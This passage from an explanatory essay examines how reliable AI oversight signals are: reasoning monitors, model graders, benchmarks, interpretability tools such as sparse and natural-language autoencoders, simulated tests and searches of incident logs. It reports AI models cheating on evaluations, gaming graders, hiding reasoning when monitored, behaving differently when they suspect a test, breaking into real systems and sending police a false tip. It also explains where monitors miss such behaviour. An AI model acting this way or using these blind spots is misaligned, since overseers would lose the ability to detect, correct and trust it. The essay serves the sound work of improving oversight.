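compared with 1 percent before anyone read anything. Suppose the next model misbehaves just as often, but its reasoning reveals only 40 cases. The chance for a task without an alarm triples to 0.6 percent. Meanwhile the number of alarms falls from 179 to 139, which could easily look like an improvement in behaviour. A falling alarm count therefore means little unless a separate test shows that the reasoning is as revealing as it was before.

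### Summaries of reasoning

Some developers give outsiders a model-written summary of the reasoning instead of the original. A monitor that reads the summary is two steps away from the computation. By the data-processing inequality, the summary can't contain more information about the case than the full text, and it may contain much less. For example, 20,000 words of reasoning might include one sentence in which the agent decides to copy the expected answer into a file instead of calculating it. The summary "the agent inspected the test and completed the file" would be accurate but would omit the decision to copy the answer.

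METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found signs of such a loss in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A monitor tried to catch agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. Access to the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 raised the share it caught by more than 50 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, access made much less difference. METR had the full reasoning for GPT-5 but only summaries for Claude.

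The summaries may not be the reason. METR points out that monitors caught Claude very often even without its reasoning, which leaves little room for improvement. If a monitor already catches 90 percent of cases, more information can add at most 10 percentage points. A fairer comparison would test the monitor on the same runs, once with the full reasoning and once with the summary. Outsiders usually can't do this, but the developer can, and should at least keep the original text in case investigators need it later.

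### When a model grades the work

Besides records, overseers often want judgments, such as whether an answer is safe or a piece of research is any good. Having a model read and score the work is much cheaper than asking an expert, and many published safety figures depend on such scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model scored Mythos 5.2 as having recognised a test and let that shape a choice. The judge worked from another system's investigation of the model's internal states, so the 43 percent is an estimate based on other estimates, like the smokestack figure in the first section. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 percent, but the difference is evidence of a change in the models only if the judge applied the same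 standard to both.

Model graders can agree closely with people when they have specific things to check. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems for physical settings, such as robots, recognise and respond to risks. Two experts independently scored 400 responses and settled their disagreements, and several models scored the same responses. The graders had to check whether each response identified the source of the risk, chose a suitable next action, and included any question or safety limit the situation called for. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the experts. On the 100 responses about longer sequences of events, it wrongly passed 3 of the 51 that the experts had failed (5.9 percent). With only 51 failed responses to test on, the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent.

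The test also left out some of the difficulty of deciding whether a new idea is good. Every response in it was already the same general kind of reaction as a reference answer, so the graders only had to judge the content, which is more like marking an exam with an answer key.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge, without an answer key, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

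The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60 percent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would do so in 77 percent. They had to estimate this because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, they randomly drew one score from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, then compared the two scores. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83 percent of the time.

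With 92 pairs, a grader that guesses will score between about 40 and 60 percent most of the time:

$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 50\% \pm 10\%$$

Fable 5 is at the edge of that range. It was the best of 19 models, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60 percent on average. But luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 rose from 48 percent to 60 percent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and that it improved by the same amount in a second test where it scored one proposal at a time. It was the only model that improved in both tests.

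Strength in other areas does not seem to carry over. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover, and Fable 5 erred more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It agreed with the researcher on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more closely, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models had partly been scoring how closely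 a proposal answered the question rather than the value of the research.

Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The same swap is a useful check on any grader. It requires no expert, because the order has nothing to do with quality and any change in the score is therefore error.

The human scores are a weak reference measurement. Before the discussions, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because one researcher had a clear preference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes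 each. So when a model and an expert disagree about an ordinary pair of proposals, only the results of the research could show which of them is wrong.

### Agreement can hide missed dangers

A model grader can agree with a human in most cases and still miss every case with a risk. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes a small pilot in which a model labelled the safety risk in 54 cases. It agreed with a human's labels in 72.2 percent of them. A program that always gave the human's most common label, which the human gave to 43 cases, would have scored 79.6 percent. The other 11 cases were the ones with a risk, and the model labelled none of them correctly.

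A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the pilot it was 0.14, with a 95 percent range that included zero. The pilot is far too small to describe model graders in general, and one person wrote both the cases and the labels. But the grader had an advantage it would lack in real use, because its instructions described the expected behaviour in each case.

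Anyone who relies on a grader should therefore check how many of the dangerous cases it catches, and compare it with people on the same cases. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares how closely each model agrees with a panel of reviewers with how closely individual reviewers agree with the panel. This is a sensible design because a grader can't reasonably be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with one another. If people also score a random sample of the work, the prediction-powered methods from the previous section can correct the grader's average score, though not its individual scores.

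### Benchmark scores and estimated task lengths

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its result looks like a measurement because a program often checks the answers, but people use the number of passes to estimate ability. A model may pass a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in it, which reveals little about whether the model could do the work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

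The difficulty of the tasks can also be an estimate. METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Timing people is practical for a ten-minute task but expensive for one that takes several days. The longest tasks are therefore the most likely to have estimated lengths, and the best models' scores depend mainly on those tasks.

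Suppose last year's best model had a time horizon of 4 hours, based on tasks that people had been timed on, and this year's has one of 16 hours, based on estimated task times. The horizon has apparently doubled twice in a year, or once every six months. With the same passes and failures, it would have doubled only once if skilled people actually needed 8 hours for the longer tasks, and three times, or once every four months, if they needed 32 hours.

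An error that affects every task length by the same factor does less harm. If all the lengths are double their true values, every horizon doubles too, and the growth rate stays the same. The danger comes from comparing tasks whose lengths were timed with tasks whose lengths were estimated. Timing people on a few randomly chosen long tasks would show how far off the estimates are. Whoever estimates the rest shouldn't know which tasks the models have solved, because they may then overestimate the length of tasks that models find hard.

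AISI's figures of 40 and 6 minutes for mathematics without written working are also estimates of difficulty. They imply a nearly sevenfold increase, but if each were wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the true increase could be as small as 1.7-fold or as large as 27-fold. The evidence that there was an increase is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

### When training acts on the signal

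A model's reasoning or score resembles a virtual sensor until developers train a model on the signal that overseers watch. The trained model can then learn to fail in ways the signal misses, whereas a boiler can't learn which faults its pressure gauge fails to register.

When a controller uses a boiler's gauge reading, an error in the gauge has a limited effect on the boiler. If the controller holds the reading at 10 bar and the gauge reads 1 bar too low, the true pressure rises to 11 bar. Engineers can calculate that error from the error in the gauge, and it grows no further. Training, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers inside a model in whatever direction raises the score. Both better work and any flaw that the grader mistakes for better work raise it.

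Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers in 1,000. The grader catches the 90 that are obviously bad and passes the 10 that are subtly wrong. Training on the grader's scores then removes all the obvious ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously bad answers | 90 | 0 |
| Subtly bad answers | 10 | 10 |
| Failures that the grader reports | 90 | 0 |
| Share of bad answers that it catches | 90% | 0% |

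The model has really improved, since it now gives 10 bad answers where it used to give 100. But the grader, which was a good monitor before the training, can no longer find any of the remaining 10. If these subtly wrong answers also score higher than honest ones, more training will make them more common, and the reported quality will rise as the real quality falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, believes something like this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he considers very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value and much worse at working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not the result of a controlled test.

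Written reasoning has the same weakness. If training penalises every mention of cheating, the model could raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It has accidentally graded the reasoning of several models and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The accidental grading may also have been too weak to affect monitorability.

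Excluding reasoning from grading may not fully protect it. In OpenAI's November study, training on text from other models could also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Unlike a thermocouple, a model can change its output when it is monitored, even without further training. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was reading it.

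Drift in a plant is usually unrelated to what the alarm is for, so occasional calibration can correct it. Training on a monitored signal tends to push errors towards cases that the monitor can't detect, and a grader's agreement with experts before training doesn't show whether it will agree with them afterwards. Developers should repeat the comparison with experts after each round of training, using a random sample that includes answers with high scores. They should also keep at least one check out of training, just as a plant should hold back some of its reference measurements. If developers keep retraining until a failure on that check disappears, they are training on it too.

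## AI oversight based on reconstructed internal states and simulated tests

A model's written reasoning may leave out part of the computation behind an answer, but an overseer with access to the model can also examine the computation itself. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A computer can record these measured values exactly, without the noise of a physical sensor. But a person can't tell from several thousand numbers whether the model is about to cheat, so researchers use other models to turn the numbers into something readable. The result is a reconstruction with its own errors.

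Safety tests can have a similar problem. The log of an agent's actions in a test is exact. But if another model wrote the emails, files and websites that the agent saw, the log gives only an estimate of what the agent would do with real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as the Russian language or a cooking recipe. The list is long because of the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises. It holds that a language model represents more features than an activation has numbers, so the features have to overlap. For an activation $x$, a common version works as follows:

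1. Encode: compute a strength for every feature, $f = \max(W_e x + b_e,\, 0)$.
2. Keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild: add up the remaining features in proportion to their strengths, $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$.
4. Subtract: the error is $e = x - \hat{x}$.

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make the error small on average. A monitor that receives only the features misses anything that the model represents only in the error.

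*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) examined the reconstruction error of autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Autoencoders trained on general text missed structure that a linear formula could partly predict, so their lists could in principle have included it. Autoencoders trained on medical text had a smaller error on medical text, and less of that error was linearly predictable. An autoencoder's training text therefore affects what it leaves out, and one trained on general text may miss rare dangers because such text seldom contains them.

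Even an error of zero does not show that the features are the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simple case where all activations lie along one line. Take the activation (10, 0, 0). Two autoencoders could rebuild it perfectly in different ways:

$$(10,0,0) = (5,\,28.4,\,0) + (5,\,-28.4,\,0) = (5,\,0,\,28.4) + (5,\,0,\,-28.4)$$

The activation is zero in the second and third coordinates, but the first autoencoder's features point mostly along the second and the other's mostly along the third. Deleting a feature to see what it does could also mislead researchers. Removing one of the first autoencoder's two features leaves an activation nearly three times as long as the original, pointing in a different direction. Real activations vary in many directions, which should narrow the choice of features, but a low reconstruction error alone isn't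 enough to identify the right ones.

### Simple classifiers on the raw activations

A sparse feature is computed from the raw activation, which serves as its reference measurement. Researchers usually monitor the activation with a linear classifier, or probe, which multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. They train the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. By the data-processing inequality, the features can't contain more information than the activation, but like other preprocessing, they could still help when labelled examples are scarce.

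In practice the benefit has been small, and unequal comparisons can exaggerate it, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, explains. Some studies gave the feature-based classifier information from a whole passage but gave the baseline classifier only the activation at the last word. When *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added a baseline that also combined activations from the whole passage, the features' apparent advantage shrank. The survey warns that this does not explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models and choice of features.

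*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a starker example, comparing the two methods on a network that analyses particle-detector data. A linear classifier predicted the error in the network's estimates of direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single sparse feature from the autoencoder passed the researchers' checks for that task. A combination of features might have done better, and the autoencoder's task was harder because it learned without labels.

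When a danger has plenty of labelled examples, an overseer should start with a classifier trained on the raw activations. Sparse features are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. If a feature seems to matter, the overseer can collect examples and train a classifier to check the feature.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A newer method produces sentences instead of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, writes a short description of one activation. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. To keep the descriptions in readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another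 model. The main training then rewarded the pair for a small squared error between the rebuilt and original activations, but it did not reward descriptions for being true. The rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

Some of the claims are easy to check against the text that produced the activation, since the verbalizer sees only the activation. Lek, Xia and colleagues did this for four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). A separate model split each description into claims and looked for support for them in the text. Another judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and similar properties.

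| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

The descriptions were useful, though mostly unsupported. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true.

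These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because a claim about a word the model is planning to write can be true of the activation without any support in the text so far. For example, when Opus 4.6 reached the end of a couplet's first line, "grab it", the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Invented names are harder to explain this way. Nobody knows how many of the unsupported claims are true of the activation, because there is no independent record of what an activation means.

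More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as the reconstructions improved. They also show why a more informative description may not get a higher reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the verbalizer gets no reward for this true statement.

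In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) also tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a description from a slightly falsified copy, by having it rebuild activations from different descriptions and comparing the results with the original activations. The right description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy with one claim changed to something false, the right description gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2 percent of the time in 35 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. The test treats the original description as true, although it may already have contained several false claims, so the test may have compared a description containing a few errors with a copy containing one more. Even so, a good reconstruction is little evidence that any particular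 sentence is correct.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests, but the descriptions became vague when they used the same reward throughout training. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it can't directly correct a false claim about the plans of the model being described.

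### Planted facts with known answers

Researchers can check claims about the model itself by planting a fact and seeing whether the descriptions reveal it. Bazzani and Mossing used models trained to keep a secret word and asked a judge to guess the word from the descriptions. In another test, they marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong one in the thirty-first. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. The descriptions then had to reveal that cause. A third test used office tasks in which a tool was broken and the model had invented a result without admitting it.

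Improvements to the verbalizer helped on many tests but not on the one with misleading marks, possibly because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including verbalizer descriptions, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

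Every such test should include that comparison with the transcript, because a description can succeed just by repeating the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) recovered the input text from the activations and gave it to a second model that had no access to them. The second model matched the describing method on half of the tasks. The result also depends on how strong the reading model is. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language or a book's period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone.

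Editing a description provides another kind of evidence. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, but it showed that the description had identified something that affected what the model wrote.

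The descriptions have also produced useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found English translations of questions paired with untranslated answers. In a planned test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Agents with the descriptions could discover the underlying cause without seeing the training data. Sparse features did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the general idea of exploiting the reward.

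The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific flaws but not the general idea. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle reporting it. A description that doesn't mention cheating is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, as is written reasoning that doesn't mention it.

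### Tests in which a model writes the surroundings

In a simulated test, one model generates the environment that another model acts in. Suppose an agent asks to read a company's inbox. No inbox exists, so a second model writes plausible emails and returns them. If the agent then deletes one and lists the inbox again, the second model has to leave out the deleted email. Real software does this automatically, but a language model may not. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a basic tension between how language models generate text and the strict rules of a working program.

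Simulation is less expensive than building a working copy of a company's software for each test, because a model can improvise the software from a paragraph of instructions. It is also safer, since an agent that blackmails a fictional engineer harms nobody. Researchers can also repeat a rare situation hundreds of times while changing one detail, which real records almost never allow. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated testing system, uses this control to find the cause of a failure. The paper acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real ambiguity or unreliable tools. It proposes moving on to test copies of real applications, and then to limited real work in which a person approves any action with serious consequences.

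Models can also play the users in tests of AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real people and separates two kinds of error. Simulated users may behave differently, for instance by being politer or wordier, and they may judge the result differently. An agent could therefore do well with simulated users and still frustrate real ones.

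### Whether models recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if its input contains signs of a test, and it may not write down that it suspects one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for suspicion in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random positions in each response. They counted a response as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

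In real coding sessions, this method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 safety and ability evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. This supports using the method to compare tests, but the rates are not reliable in absolute terms. In a test about blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than it showed up in the descriptions. Sampling probably explains much of this gap, because if signs of suspicion appear at 1 percent of positions, 50 random positions will include one only about 40 percent of the time. Describing every position in a long transcript would take too much computation.

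Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of episodes where they responded once, and in 6 percent where they controlled the robot step by step. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of the episodes with suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused that difference and occurred in a fifth of episodes, the test would report

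$$0.2 \times 24\% + 0.8 \times 39\% = 36\%$$

instead of 39 percent. That is a small error, but it would grow with the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test. Suspicion may not be the cause, though. An obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse.

A simulated test can be checked against a sample of real tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's everyday use of a coding agent and reran them in its test environment. Because the tasks are the same, any extra suspicion that the model is being tested must come from the environment, which the researchers can improve. Suspicion caused by the task itself is harder to remove. If nobody yet gives models control of something very dangerous, a model that receives it has good reason to suspect a test.

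Another approach starts from real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared this method with real use of GPT-5.2. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, much closer than the rates in traditional tests. But ordinary conversations contain few of the rare situations that handcrafted tests are useful for, so overseers still need both methods.

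### When the surroundings are real

A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Correcting this mistake might not have prevented the break-ins. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

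AISI had a related incident while testing the same model with internet access, which AISI had deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Researchers then studied similar situations in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models they tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model may act more recklessly than in real use if it thinks nobody can be harmed, or more carefully if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

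### Real logs and how long they go unread

Logs of real actions avoid these problems, but only if someone finds the important entries. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, so the police had little reason to raise an alarm. The department later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

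On 9 October, 83 days after the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case and others in which models had worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic could still quote the tip, so a record of the action existed, and the delay came from the time it took to find it. The company switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

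Anthropic's investigation of the four break-ins shows how hard it can be to find such incidents. Anthropic first used AI agents to pick out and search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

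Finding the four incidents again is a useful check, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The second stage also relied on a model's judgment. People could read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded, but random checks are as poor at finding rare events here as in a plant. Even if a sample of 3,000 transcripts contained no incidents, some 470,000 of the discarded transcripts could still contain them.

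Staff could test the search more efficiently by planting incidents. They could add records of invented break-ins and false tips to a copy of the logs, without telling whoever runs the search, and count how many the search finds. If they planted 59 varied examples and the search found them all, they could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 percent of incidents of those kinds.
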